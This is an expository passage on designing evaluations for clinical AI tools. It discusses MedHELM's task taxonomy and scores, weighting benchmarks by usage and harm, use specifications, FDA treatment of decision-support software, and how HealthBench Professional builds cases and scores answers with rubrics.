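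The second part was more useful. The clinicians rated the list's coverage of routine medical tasks at 4.21 out of 5 on average and left 107 comments. In response, the team added 23 tasks and one subcategory, giving 121 tasks in 22 subcategories. The list grew by almost a quarter after the clinicians had rated it highly, so a good coverage rating is weak evidence that a list is complete. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* reports that the clinicians were all physicians, although the list includes work done by nurses, scribes, researchers and administrators.

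A harder check would use real queries. The team could take 200 that were not used to build the list and ask two clinicians from each role to independently assign each query to a task. Queries that fit no task would show what the list is missing, and disagreements between the two clinicians would show where the boundaries between tasks are vague.

### MedHELM's benchmarks and scores

After finishing the list, the MedHELM team looked for a benchmark for every subcategory. The published suite has 37 benchmarks, of which 19 already existed, 5 were adapted from existing datasets and 13 are new. Twelve of the new ones use health records. Administration had so few usable datasets that the team worked with Stanford's hospital system to make some for tasks such as sorting referrals. Making the list before looking for data is useful because it shows which tasks still need a test.

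The full coverage that MedHELM describes applies only to subcategories. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories have a single benchmark each, and the other seven have 22 between them, so most of the 121 tasks have no benchmark of their own. A subcategory's score may rest on one dataset from one hospital, and the paper warns against firm conclusions about such subcategories.

The team tested nine models and averaged their scores within each category, on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest win rates, each winning 66% of its head-to-head comparisons with the other models across the benchmarks.

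| Category | Benchmarks | Range for nine models | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 12 | 0.63–0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 0.74–0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0.53–0.63 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

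Models score higher on MedHELM's note-writing benchmarks than on its administrative ones. MedHELM suggests that models are naturally good at free text and may have seen little administrative data in training, but some of the gap probably comes from differences in scoring. Judge models graded all six note-writing benchmarks and tended to give high marks, with average clarity ratings above 4.7 out of 5. All five administrative benchmarks compare the output with a fixed answer, which usually leaves no room for partial credit. Comparing two models within a category is therefore safer than comparing one model's scores across categories.

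The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The online leaderboard now includes newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5 led it on 5 February 2026 with a win rate of 0.703, just ahead of o4-mini at 0.697, according to Good Judgment's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026), a question on a forecasting site. Both are 2025 models. A win rate also depends on which models are compared, so 0.703 on the newer leaderboard isn't necessarily better than 0.66 on the old one.

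Some of the benchmarks have become saturated, meaning that they no longer separate good models. AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA*, a page in a Stanford collection of test results, covers 13 models from a later MedHELM release and marks the licensing-exam questions as saturated. AIMS's *MedHELM EHRSQL* marks a test of turning clinical questions into database queries as not saturated.

A hospital can add its own tests to MedHELM. According to CRFM's *MedHELM*, the documentation from the Stanford centre that hosts the project, this requires a text file of instructions for the model, a spreadsheet with one case per row, and a settings file that names the scoring method. A hospital could add tests this way to a subcategory where MedHELM has only one benchmark. On MedHELM's software page, updated in September 2026, the project invites hospitals to contribute private datasets.

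### Other ways to divide the work

MedHELM groups tasks by what they do for the clinician, while developers of language software more often group them by what the model does with the text. The eCream Project's *ECREAM-LLM Leaderboard*, which covers emergency and acute medicine in six languages, includes tests for named entity recognition (finding mentions of things such as drugs or diseases) and relation extraction (working out how those things are connected). BigBIO, a library of more than 126 biomedical datasets, sorts them into 12 task types of this kind.

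Labels such as "information extraction" are useful to someone repairing a model. If the model misses drug names in referral letters, discharge notes and clinic notes, the developer can look for one fault instead of three. But a hospital can learn little from these labels about which jobs a model can do. Extracting a patient's smoking status for a research database and extracting a penicillin allergy before surgery are both information extraction, but missing the allergy could kill the patient within hours.

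Another option is to group tasks by the stages of a doctor's work. DoctorFLAN, a Chinese dataset built on the experts' list of 22 tasks described in the previous section, has one task before diagnosis, about ten in diagnosis, nine in treatment and two after treatment. This structure helps people remember what they do, but it leaves the stages very uneven and some tasks hard to place. For example, *Enabling doctor-centric medical AI with LLMs through workflow-aligned tasks and benchmarks* puts disease grading (rating how severe an illness is) under treatment in one table and under diagnosis in another.

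The uneven number of tasks per phase also affects the results. The DoctorFLAN test has 25 questions per task, so the phase before diagnosis has only 25 questions, while the diagnosis phase has about 250. The DoctorFLAN paper reports that every model did worse in diagnosis and treatment than in the other two phases. But in its figures, GPT-4 and Claude 3 both scored lowest before diagnosis, with 8.00 and 7.80 out of 10. These are old models, and 25 questions on one task are too few to show how well any model handles a phase of care.

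DoctorFLAN also shows that a realistic list of tasks doesn't guarantee realistic test cases. The researchers drew much of the material from multiple-choice exam questions and an online medical encyclopaedia, sorted it into the 22 tasks and had GPT-4 write fuller answers. A question in the "treatment plan" group may therefore be an exam question.

The simplest approach is to use a few broad groups, like the four in the Brussels study. Broad groups are easy to explain, and each one gets plenty of cases. But they also hide many differences between tasks. For example, "decision support" would include both a question about the normal dose of paracetamol and a request to choose a chemotherapy regimen.

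A hospital could combine these approaches by organising its list by clinical job and labelling every test case with the language task, the stage of care and the type of user. It could then report results by job for the people choosing a tool and by language task for the people fixing it.

### Weighting tasks by use

To get a single score from a set of tests, someone has to decide how much each test counts. MedHELM's overall average gives every benchmark equal weight, so decision support, with 12 of the 37 benchmarks, makes up 32% of the score, and administration, with five, makes up 14%. These weights depend on how many datasets the team found or made, which has little to do with how any hospital uses AI.

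To weight MedHELM's category scores by its own usage, a hospital can multiply each category's score by that category's share of use and add up the results. The example below uses MedHELM's scores and invented usage shares.

| | Specialist clinic | Patient-message team |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 60% | 10% |
| Medical research assistance | 20% | 0% |
| Clinical note generation | 10% | 30% |
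| Patient communication and education | 10% | 50% |
| Administration and workflow | 0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek R1, weighted score | 0.734 | **0.831** |
| o3-mini, weighted score | **0.781** | 0.813 |

For example, R1's score for the clinic is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.734. Given the same task scores, the clinic should prefer o3-mini and the message team should prefer R1.

The two models tie on notes and administration, so only the other three categories affect the choice. If *d*, *r* and *p* are the shares of decision support, research and patient communication, o3-mini's lead is 0.07*d* + 0.05*r* − 0.05*p*. R1 scores higher only when *p* is greater than *r* + 1.4*d*. A hospital that knows its shares only roughly can use this condition to check whether the uncertainty could change its choice. For the message team, R1 would still score higher if the estimates were off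 by ten points.

The category scores are averages too, so a single benchmark can account for much of a model's lead. Nearly half of o3-mini's lead in decision support comes from EHRSHOT, in which models predict whether a clinical event will occur. o3-mini scored 0.64 and R1 scored 0.22. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheapest models, scored highest at 0.91, which makes it doubtful that the test measures general clinical ability. A clinic that doesn't use AI for predictions should leave EHRSHOT out, which would shrink o3-mini's lead for the clinic above from 0.047 to about 0.03. Most of o3-mini's lead in research comes from the database-query test. R1's lead in patient communication is more consistent, because it scored higher on all eight benchmarks.

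### Weighting tasks by possible harm

A missed drug interaction usually matters more than a mistake in an email to a colleague, but usage shares count every request equally. To account for this, clinicians can rate how much harm a typical mistake in each task would do, taking into account how likely the user is to miss it. The team then multiplies each task's share of use by its harm rating and rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

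Suppose a tool's work is 50% emails, 45% chart summaries and 5% checks for drug interactions, and clinicians rate the harm from a mistake at 1, 4 and 20, respectively. Multiplying each task's share by its harm rating and rescaling the results to total 100% gives weights of about 15%, 55% and 30%. A model that scores 0.95 on emails, 0.90 on summaries and 0.40 on interactions would have an overall score of 0.90 with weights based on use alone, but 0.76 with weights that include harm.

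The harm ratings are rough opinions, and nobody can show that a missed interaction is exactly 20 times as bad as a poor email. The team should try several plausible sets of ratings and check whether the same model ranks first each time. If it doesn't, the choice of model depends on a judgement about harm, which clinicians should make openly.

Even with good harm weights, an average lets strong results on one task make up for dangerous results on another. A score of 0.76 might look acceptable to someone who doesn't know that the model misses most drug interactions. For tasks where a mistake could kill or permanently injure someone, a minimum score is better than a weight. A model that falls below the minimum shouldn't be used for that task, even if it scores well on others.

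### Auditing the cases in an existing benchmark

A hospital that wants to use a published benchmark should first find out what is in it. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple (2026) did this for six public benchmarks with a total of 20,034 health questions. They removed 1,327 questions that seemed to come from health professionals, which left 18,707 of the kind that members of the public ask.

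They then labelled each question in 16 fields covering its context (such as the person's age group and whether it included test results), its topic and what the person wanted. GPT-5.2 did most of the labelling, and a simple program labelled the questions based on data from fitness trackers. As a check, Claude Opus 4.5 labelled nearly 5,000 of the questions and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 90% of labels. Two physicians also reviewed 80 questions and found 97% of the labels reasonable, though this check was fairly lenient, like the one on ChatEHR's labels.

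Finally, the team compared the mix of benchmark questions with a national survey of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Managing chronic disease was the main reason for 39% of visits but accounted for only 5.5% of questions. Preventive care made up 23% of visits and 2.7% of questions. New symptoms accounted for about 24% of both. Only 110 questions (0.6%) contained text copied from a medical record.

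The comparison is approximate, as Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge, because visits to a doctor aren't the same as questions to a chatbot. Someone with stable diabetes may see a doctor four times a year without having anything to ask a computer. The fitness-tracker questions also distort the mix, because the benchmark includes 3,271 of them, made from only 857 cases, and none are labelled as chronic care. But leaving them out raises the share of chronic care only to 6.7%, so the gap is real even if its exact size is uncertain. The finding that just 4.6% of questions concern people over 65 is weaker, because it counts only questions that mention or imply the person's age, and many older people don't give theirs.

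The audit also shows why counts matter as well as percentages. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 questions, but 62 were forum posts and only nine were in the group of benchmarks that includes conversations with a chatbot. If a model handled all nine safely, its true failure rate could still be as high as 28%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 cases with no failures. A benchmark that copies the real mix of questions will nearly always have too few of the rare, dangerous ones, so it needs extra cases for these. The team can report the extra cases separately or reweight them so they don't distort the overall score.

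For clinical AI, a usage log is a better comparison than a survey of visits. MedHELM's mix of benchmarks looks quite different from the work in the Brussels log. Decision support was 11% of conversations there but makes up 32% of MedHELM's benchmarks. Summaries and note writing together were 47% of conversations, while MedHELM's note generation category, which covers both, has 16% of the benchmarks. Finding a specific fact in the chart was the most common use in Brussels, at 37%, but none of MedHELM's 22 subcategories is devoted to it. Its overall score would therefore be a poor way for that hospital to choose a model, though this doesn't make MedHELM a bad benchmark.

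### When present use is a poor guide to need

Weighting tasks by use can hide a tool's weaknesses, because clinicians may avoid a task that the tool does badly. The task then gets a low weight, so poor performance on it barely affects the score and developers have little reason to improve it. Note-taking is a likely example, since it was rare in the Stanford chatbot without chart access but common in the Brussels assistant.

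One remedy is to ask clinicians what they need. DoctorFLAN's researchers surveyed doctors at 13 large Chinese hospitals, asking how much their efficiency would improve if AI helped with each of the 22 tasks. Of the 71 doctors left after the researchers removed careless responses, 46.5% already used language models in their clinical work. The highest-rated tasks included summarising cases, looking up medications and explaining operations to patients. *LLMs for Doctors* (2024), an earlier paper on the project, treats the ratings as a guide to which tasks AI should take on first.

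But surveys of need have problems too. Most of the 22 tasks scored above 4 out of 5, so the ratings barely separate urgent needs from those that would just be nice to meet. The doctors took only about three minutes on average to complete the questionnaire, which also asked them to suggest missing tasks. Making people choose, for example by asking them to divide 100 points among the tasks, is more informative, and so is measuring how long each task takes them now.

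Present use and need should be considered separately. A hospital choosing a model for next month should weight its tests by present use and possible harm, because those determine where mistakes will happen. A developer deciding what to build next should give more weight to need. Either can set aside perhaps a fifth of the test budget for tasks that clinicians want help with but rarely bring to the tool.

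Testing these neglected tasks also helps explain why clinicians rarely use the model for them. If the model writes poor discharge summaries in the test, that may be why clinicians stopped asking for them. If it writes good ones, the cause is probably something else. The button may be hard to find, the tool may not have access to the right notes, or clinicians may have tried it a year ago, when the model was worse.

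## Specifying a single use before testing it

An entry on a task list is too short to build a test from. "Summarise the patient's chart" could mean writing half a page for the nurse on the next shift or preparing a family doctor for a visit, and a summary that suits one could mislead the other. Before writing any test cases, the team should write a use specification, about a page long, that answers eight questions about one use case. Who uses the tool? When do they use it? What information does it get? What does it return? What does the user do next? Who makes the decision? Which errors could harm the patient? What is the alternative to using the tool?

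### Two specifications side by side

Suppose a family doctor uses AI for two tasks in caring for the woman with the lisinopril cough. The first is to suggest diagnoses the doctor hasn't considered. The second is to summarize her chart when the doctor takes over her care from a colleague.

| | Diagnoses not yet considered | Summary before a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A family doctor | A family doctor who has never met the patient |
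| Moment | After examining the patient and listing the likely causes | Five minutes before the visit |
| Information | The findings and the doctor's own list, typed in | Eleven years of notes, letters, drug lists and results from the EHR |
| What comes back | Up to five further diagnoses, each with a reason | One page, with a link from each statement to its source |
| Next action | Dismisses each suggestion or looks into it | Starts the visit, and may paste parts of the summary into the visit note |
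| Who decides | The doctor, who knows the findings | The doctor, who hasn't read the chart |
| Harmful errors | Missing a dangerous condition that the doctor also missed; a suggestion that leads to a risky procedure | A false statement; leaving out an allergy or another important fact |
| Alternative | The doctor thinks again for the same length of time | The doctor searches the chart for five minutes |

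A family doctor asks the question in both cases, so the test patients should come from family practice, and family doctors should judge whether the output is useful. A lung specialist would already have thought of most causes of a long-lasting cough, so a list that helps a family doctor might add nothing for the specialist.

The doctor asks for diagnoses after making their own list, so each test case needs such a list, and the score should count only what the model adds. Suppose the doctor's list already contains the right diagnosis in 70 of 100 cases. Model A names the right diagnosis in 80 cases, but the doctor had missed it in only 12 of them. Model B names it in 60, including 20 that the doctor had missed. An ordinary diagnosis test would rank A first, though B is better for this use. The summary has to be short enough to read in the time the doctor has, so four pages are too long for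 a doctor with five minutes, however accurate they are.

Doctors type short, selective descriptions, so the diagnosis cases should be written that way rather than as polished exam vignettes. The summary test needs whole charts, with their repeated paragraphs, outdated drug lists and contradictory entries, because giving the model a tidy extract removes the hardest part of the task. If the summary links each statement to a note, graders have to open the notes and check that they support the statements.

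The biggest difference comes from what the doctor does next. If the diagnosis tool suggests whooping cough and the doctor has good reason to rule it out, the false suggestion wastes a few seconds. If the summary wrongly lists a 2021 stroke, the doctor may paste that into the visit note. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) warns that documentation tools can put factual errors into the record this way. The next doctor will read the stroke as history, and the next AI summary may repeat it. A tester who checks that later summary against the chart will find support for the false claim. Test charts should therefore date from before the hospital started using the tool, if possible.

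The diagnosis test can allow several wrong suggestions for each useful one, but the summary test should count every false statement. Wrong suggestions can still do harm, since one may lead to a lung biopsy, and a doctor who sees four silly suggestions for every good one will stop reading them. The diagnosis test should separately record any suggestion that would expose the patient to a risky procedure.

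The doctor makes the decision whether an AI suggests a diagnosis or summarizes a chart, but this protects the patient much better with a diagnosis, because a doctor who has examined the patient can judge whether it fits. A doctor who reads a summary without having read the chart usually can't tell that a line is false or that one is missing. The Digital Medicine Society notes that "human in the loop" describes a position in the workflow and doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight. Unless a study has measured how many errors doctors catch, graders should score the summary as if nobody will correct it.

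The harmful errors determine which cases the test should include and what graders should count. The diagnosis test should include enough patients with a dangerous condition that is easy to miss. In the summary test, graders should count omissions separately, because leaving out the woman's rash from losartan could hurt her as much as adding a stroke she never had.

A score also means little without an alternative to compare it with. Suppose 100 charts each mention a past drug reaction, and doctors who search each chart for five minutes find 40 of the reactions. AI summaries that report 80 would be a big improvement. But if the hospital's pharmacists already review every chart and find 95, replacing their review with the summaries would make care worse. For diagnoses, the fair comparison is a doctor who takes a second look without AI, since the second look alone may find something new.

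### Checking an existing benchmark against the use

Once the specification is written, the team can check whether a published benchmark fits it, but benchmarks rarely come with the information needed to do this. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the makers of each benchmark publish a BenchmarkCard, a short document that lists the assumptions built into the test. The makers fill in the card once, and anyone who plans to use an AI tool then marks whether each assumption holds in their own setting.

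The card separates two kinds of assumption. Task assumptions are about the exchange between user and model, such as who writes the questions and whether there is more than one turn. A team can check these by collecting real conversations, and can often fix a mismatch by changing the benchmark. Outcome assumptions are about what people do with the answers and what happens to patients. Checking these requires a trial or a study of people's behaviour.

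One of the worked cards compares licensing-exam questions with doctors' decisions about which tests to order. It draws on the 2024 study of 2,400 real cases described earlier.

| Question on the card | Licensing exam | Does it hold when doctors order tests? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | Advising clinicians on which tests to run | Doctors would consult the model repeatedly while working towards a diagnosis |
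| Who wrote the examples? (task) | Licensing boards, mostly clinicians and teachers | Partly: the writers know medicine, but their questions differ from real patients |
| Do the examples contain all the information needed? (task) | Yes | No: doctors gather it as they go |
| One turn or several? (task) | One | No: several |
| Does the model's answer count as the final decision? (outcome) | Yes | No: the physician chooses |
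| What outcome does the test measure? (outcome) | Correct exam answers | No: the real outcome is how well doctors diagnose patients and interpret their lab tests |

An exam question might describe a man with abdominal pain and a fever, give his blood results and ultrasound report, and ask for the diagnosis. In hospital, the doctor would start with only the pain and the fever and have to decide whether to order the ultrasound. A model could answer the exam question correctly without showing that it would have asked for the scan. The team can fix this by hiding each result until the model requests it, which addresses the third and fourth rows of the table. Using real cases would address the second row. Rewriting the questions won't show whether doctors follow the model's advice or whether their patients get the right diagnosis sooner.

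The card's first row is odd, because licensing boards didn't write these questions to test AI. In the 2024 study, models ran on stored records and no doctors used them, so the answers in the last two rows come from general knowledge of how hospitals work. Those answers are surely right, but we can't tell from the study how much they matter.

To estimate how much each kind of assumption matters, Raman and colleagues reanalysed a randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used chatbots for medical advice. The models identified the condition 95% of the time when given complete questions written by doctors, 83% with questions in the public's own words, and 64% with several turns of conversation. When real users had to reach the answer themselves, they did so 34% of the time. Raman and colleagues attribute the first 31 points of the drop to task assumptions and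 the other 30 to outcome assumptions, so a better benchmark could have closed about half the gap.

The split is rough because the 30 points are what remained after subtracting the rest, so they include the effect of any task difference that nobody measured. Clinicians also know far more medicine than the people in this trial, and Raman and colleagues warn against applying the numbers elsewhere. Their advice on the order of work is more useful than the numbers. They recommend that a team test the task assumptions first, repair what it can, and only then pay for a study of the most important outcome assumptions.

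They expect objections about cost, and answer that checking task assumptions takes only a few samples of real use. A few samples are enough to discover that doctors write in fragments or ask follow-up questions, but not to show that a benchmark matches real use, since a comparison based on 20 conversations will miss all but the largest differences. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards lead to better choices. The published questions leave out which errors harm the patient and what the alternative to the tool is, so a team needs its own specification as well as the card.

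### Matching the evidence to the tool's autonomy

A team also has to decide how much evidence is enough. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) ties this to what the tool is allowed to do, using four levels of autonomy.

A level 0 tool gives only general information, such as an answer to "What is MRI?", and testers check that it is accurate, complete and readable. A level 1 tool extracts or combines information, for example by listing the medications in a discharge note. Tests should show whether important items are missing and whether each statement can be traced to its source. A level 2 tool gives advice about a particular patient, such as whether an MRI is appropriate. Testers also check whether its reasoning stays consistent when the wording changes, whether it is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and how often its advice breaks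 a guideline or ignores a reason not to give a drug. A level 3 tool can start an action under supervision. For example, it might gather earlier results, draft an order for the scan and queue it for a clinician to sign. Testers have to check the whole job and every command the tool issued, and make sure that a log shows who approved what.

Problems at one level carry over to the next. A level 2 tool that recommends losartan because it missed the 2019 rash has failed at a level 1 task, and a test of its medical reasoning alone might not reveal this. A team evaluating such a tool should therefore test its chart reading separately from its advice.

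However, autonomy alone is a poor measure of risk. Summarising a chart is level 1 and suggesting diagnoses is level 2, but the two specifications suggest that the summary may be more dangerous, because its reader is less able to notice a mistake.

The specified use can also justify departing from general advice about when a tool should withhold an answer. Ye and colleagues prefer a system that handles 20% of cases with 99% accuracy and passes the rest to a person over one that handles 80% of cases with 80% accuracy. Out of 100 cases, the first would give about 20 right answers and almost no wrong ones, while the second would give 64 right and 16 wrong. The first is clearly better for statements that a doctor may copy into the record, but a doctor looking for missed diagnoses might reasonably prefer the second.

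In a discussion paper of August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, proposed accounting for harm by placing each function on a grid. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one axis runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other shows the consequences of relying on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advising on insulin adjustments ranks high, although both only give information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

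The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes factors that can change where a function falls on the grid. The same output may carry a different risk for a generalist than for a specialist. A measurement tool that only informs can still be risky if its users can't judge whether the output is correct, and the same would apply to the chart summary. The FDA would also want developers to test the finished product as clinicians will use it, not just the language model inside it.

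None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is intended only for discussion, and *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. Covington points out that the FDA paper also doesn't specify how much evidence the agency would expect for each part of the grid.

### Intended use and use errors in medical devices

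Makers of medical devices have written down intended uses for decades. Under US rules, a device's intended use is the purpose its maker has in mind, judged from labelling, advertising and other evidence. It largely determines how the FDA regulates the device. The term "use specification" also comes from this field. Preparing one is the first step in IEC 62366-1, the international standard for making medical devices usable and safe. The specification covers the medical purpose, the patients, the users, the place of use and how the device works.

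The maker then lists the ways users could go wrong, works out which of them could cause harm, and watches representative users work through those situations, first with prototypes and finally with the finished design. A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a different result from the one the maker intended or the user expected. The standard treats malfunctions separately. With an AI summary, harm often requires both a malfunction, such as the tool inventing a stroke, and a use error, such as a clinician pasting the summary into the note without reading it.

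Analysts of use errors look at whether the user failed to notice something, misunderstood it or took the wrong action. Suppose the summary leaves out the 2019 rash because the tool loaded only the last five years of notes. If the doctor overlooks the small label that gives the dates, the developer should make it more prominent. If the doctor sees the label but still takes "no drug allergies" to mean that the patient has none, safer wording would be "no drug allergies found in notes since 2021". A test that scores only the model's text would record an omission in both cases, without showing which change would help.

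FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* connects the FDA's new grid with ISO 14971, the device risk management standard, which has makers consider both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The match is imperfect because a tool's independence is only a rough guide to how likely harm is. For example, the chart summary takes no action, but its errors can still easily reach the patient.

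### Which decision-support tools the FDA regulates

Many clinical AI tools can reach clinicians without this process, because US law doesn't count them as devices. FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) sets out the conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG trace. It must use medical information, such as notes, test results or guidelines, to support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

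Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics thought the FDA's 2022 guidance on this software imposed conditions the law didn't require. The FDA replaced that guidance with the current version on 6 January 2026. The next day, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical-device software.

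Both tools in the example could go without FDA review. Software that gives a clinician a list of diagnostic options can be exempt from the device rules. Where only one diagnosis is plausible, the FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce those rules if the software meets the other conditions and the clinician reviews the result. The FDA also gives patient summaries as an example of a function that can be exempt. A hospital that buys either tool therefore can't assume that a regulator has checked the tool's performance, and may have to write the specification and run the tests itself.

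Changing one line of a specification can change a tool's legal status. The FDA doesn't plan to oversee software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. If the software instead uses those facts to predict an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that the FDA intends to oversee. The agency reasons that clinicians in a hurry don't have time to check a recommendation and are more likely to follow a wrong one or overlook whatever the software didn't mention.

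For exempt software, FDA recommends stating the intended use, the intended user, the patient population, the information the tool needs and how its developers validated it. The output should also identify missing data. These recommendations cover much of a use specification, but they suit a list of diagnoses better than a chart summary. A doctor seeing a patient in five minutes probably isn't facing an urgent decision in FDA's sense, but wants a summary because there is no time to read the chart. Links help the doctor check what the summary includes but don't show that it omitted a finding such as a rash.

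The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. For the summary tool, a developer could give family doctors a chart and a summary with one false statement and one omission planted in it, allow them five minutes, and count how many notice each error. The FDA's human-factors guidance for devices suggests testing at least 15 people from each group of users. A sample of that size is enough to expose a common problem, but even if all 15 doctors caught the false statement, the share of all family doctors who would miss it could be as high as 18%.

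## Building test cases and scoring answers

Once a team has written a specification, it needs test cases and a rule for scoring the model's answers. HealthBench Professional, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2026 alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, illustrates most of the choices involved. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists the three uses the benchmark covers: consultations about patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA* that OpenAI began with 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot and kept 525. Each one ends with a clinician's message, and the model under test writes the reply. A judge model (a language model that grades answers) then scores the reply against a rubric, a list of criteria with points that physicians wrote for that conversation.

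### Real records or written cases

A test case can come from a real patient's record, or a doctor can write one. Real records keep the contradictions and irrelevant detail that make the job hard. But privacy rules limit who may see them, and a record shows what the doctors did, which isn't always what they should have done, so someone has to settle the right answer by reading further in the chart or asking experts. A doctor who writes a case knows the answer from the start, can publish the case, and can cover situations too rare to turn up in a sample of charts.

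Case writers also choose each detail for a reason, and a model can exploit that. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only the opening words of 50 diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine, which were too recent for the model to have seen in training. From the first 40 or so words of a puzzle that typically runs to about 1,080, GPT-5 produced a list of ten diagnoses that included the right one in 42% of cases. With three guesses it succeeded in 14% of cases, and with one guess in 12%.

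In one case the model's only input was "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this". Its first guess, a rare brain inflammation that can accompany an ovarian tumour, was correct. Nobody could diagnose a real patient from those words. The guess probably worked because journals print unusual cases, so a young woman in a journal case is much more likely to have this disease than one on a hospital ward.

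The same thing happened with questions about treatment. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the marks on four of five questions within the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of the case, partly because the questions contained the key facts. Test builders can check for this by cutting each case down to its first lines. If the scores barely fall, the test isn't measuring whether the model uses the rest of the case.

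HealthBench Professional falls between the two kinds. Its wording comes from clinicians typing to a chatbot, so it is closer to real use than an exam vignette, but the model has no chart to search.

### Typical or deliberately hard cases

If a team draws its cases at random from a usage log, the average score estimates how well the tool does in daily use. But most everyday questions are easy for a good model, so a random sample may barely distinguish the leading models. OpenAI favored hard cases instead. The Decoder reports that the hardest conversations are overrepresented 3.5 times, and that about a third of the examples come from red teaming, in which doctors deliberately tried to make the model fail.

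Enriching a test with hard questions can change which model ranks first. In the hypothetical example below, 10% of clinicians' questions are hard, compared with 35% of the test questions.

| | Score on ordinary questions | Score on hard questions | Average with 10% hard | Average with 35% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.40 | **0.850** | 0.725 |
| Model B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.825 | **0.763** |

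Model A would serve clinicians slightly better on an average day, but model B is safer with difficult questions. A team can report both averages only if it records how it sampled the questions.

Two evaluations of the same product can give very different results. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional. Before the launch, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work, and OpenAI says they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. The evaluations differed in both sampling and scoring. A reply can be safe and accurate while missing half the points on a detailed rubric, so a score of 59.0 does not mean that 41% of the answers clinicians receive are bad. The 99.6% is probably too high, however, because a doctor who asks a question often can't tell that the answer is wrong.

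OpenAI chose cases for the benchmark that its own models had done badly on. This should put OpenAI at a disadvantage in comparisons with rivals, but the effect on coverage is more of a problem. If a rival's model often got drug doses wrong and OpenAI's did not, few dosing questions would pass the filter, and the rival's weakness would hardly show. Selection also makes later progress look a little faster than it is, because models fail some cases by bad luck, and a later version will tend to do better on those even if it is no more capable.

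### Public or private cases

OpenAI published the cases, so anyone can rerun the test and check the rubrics, but developers can also practise on them. Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for TietAI, whose MDIA system combines several of Google's Gemini models with medical search tools. They tested successive versions on HealthBench Professional and found that one early version scored 74 on kidney medicine and 24 on eye medicine. They looked at which points the system was losing, then added specialist knowledge about the eyes, digestion and the nervous system. The final version scored 62.7, compared with 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. Some of the added knowledge would surely help with new patients too, but part of the 62.7 reflects practice on the test, and a hospital can't tell how much.

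Private cases avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair, and a company selling a tool could choose cases that suit it. Hospitals also have to be careful about where they send private cases. Buckley and colleagues could not pass the text of their emergency-department cases to outside companies' models, so they couldn't run one of their planned checks for that task.

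A sensible compromise is to use public benchmarks to shortlist models, then compare them on perhaps a hundred cases that have never left the hospital. A case is no longer a reliable test once the supplier has seen it, so a hospital that sends the supplier cases its model got wrong should replace them with new ones.

### Marking an answer with a rubric

Exam questions have one right answer, but a good reply to a doctor can take many forms, so a rubric lists what the reply should and should not contain. Criteria that describe something useful carry positive points, and those that describe mistakes carry negative points. The score is the sum of the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

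Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the lisinopril cough asks a chatbot what to prescribe instead, and pastes in the 2019 note about her rash from losartan. The rubric and three answers below are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names lisinopril as the likely cause | +5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a drug from an unrelated group, such as amlodipine | +7 | No | Yes | Yes |
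| Says how long the cough should take to clear | +4 | No | No | Yes |
| Recommends checking her blood pressure after the change | +4 | No | No | Yes |
| Suggests losartan | −8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Points earned | | −3 | 12 | 12 |
| Score (points ÷ 20) | | −0.15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Without the negative criterion, answer 1 would have scored 0.25 for advice that could bring back the rash. HealthBench Professional averages the case scores before setting a negative average to zero, so one harmful answer can cancel the credit from a good one.

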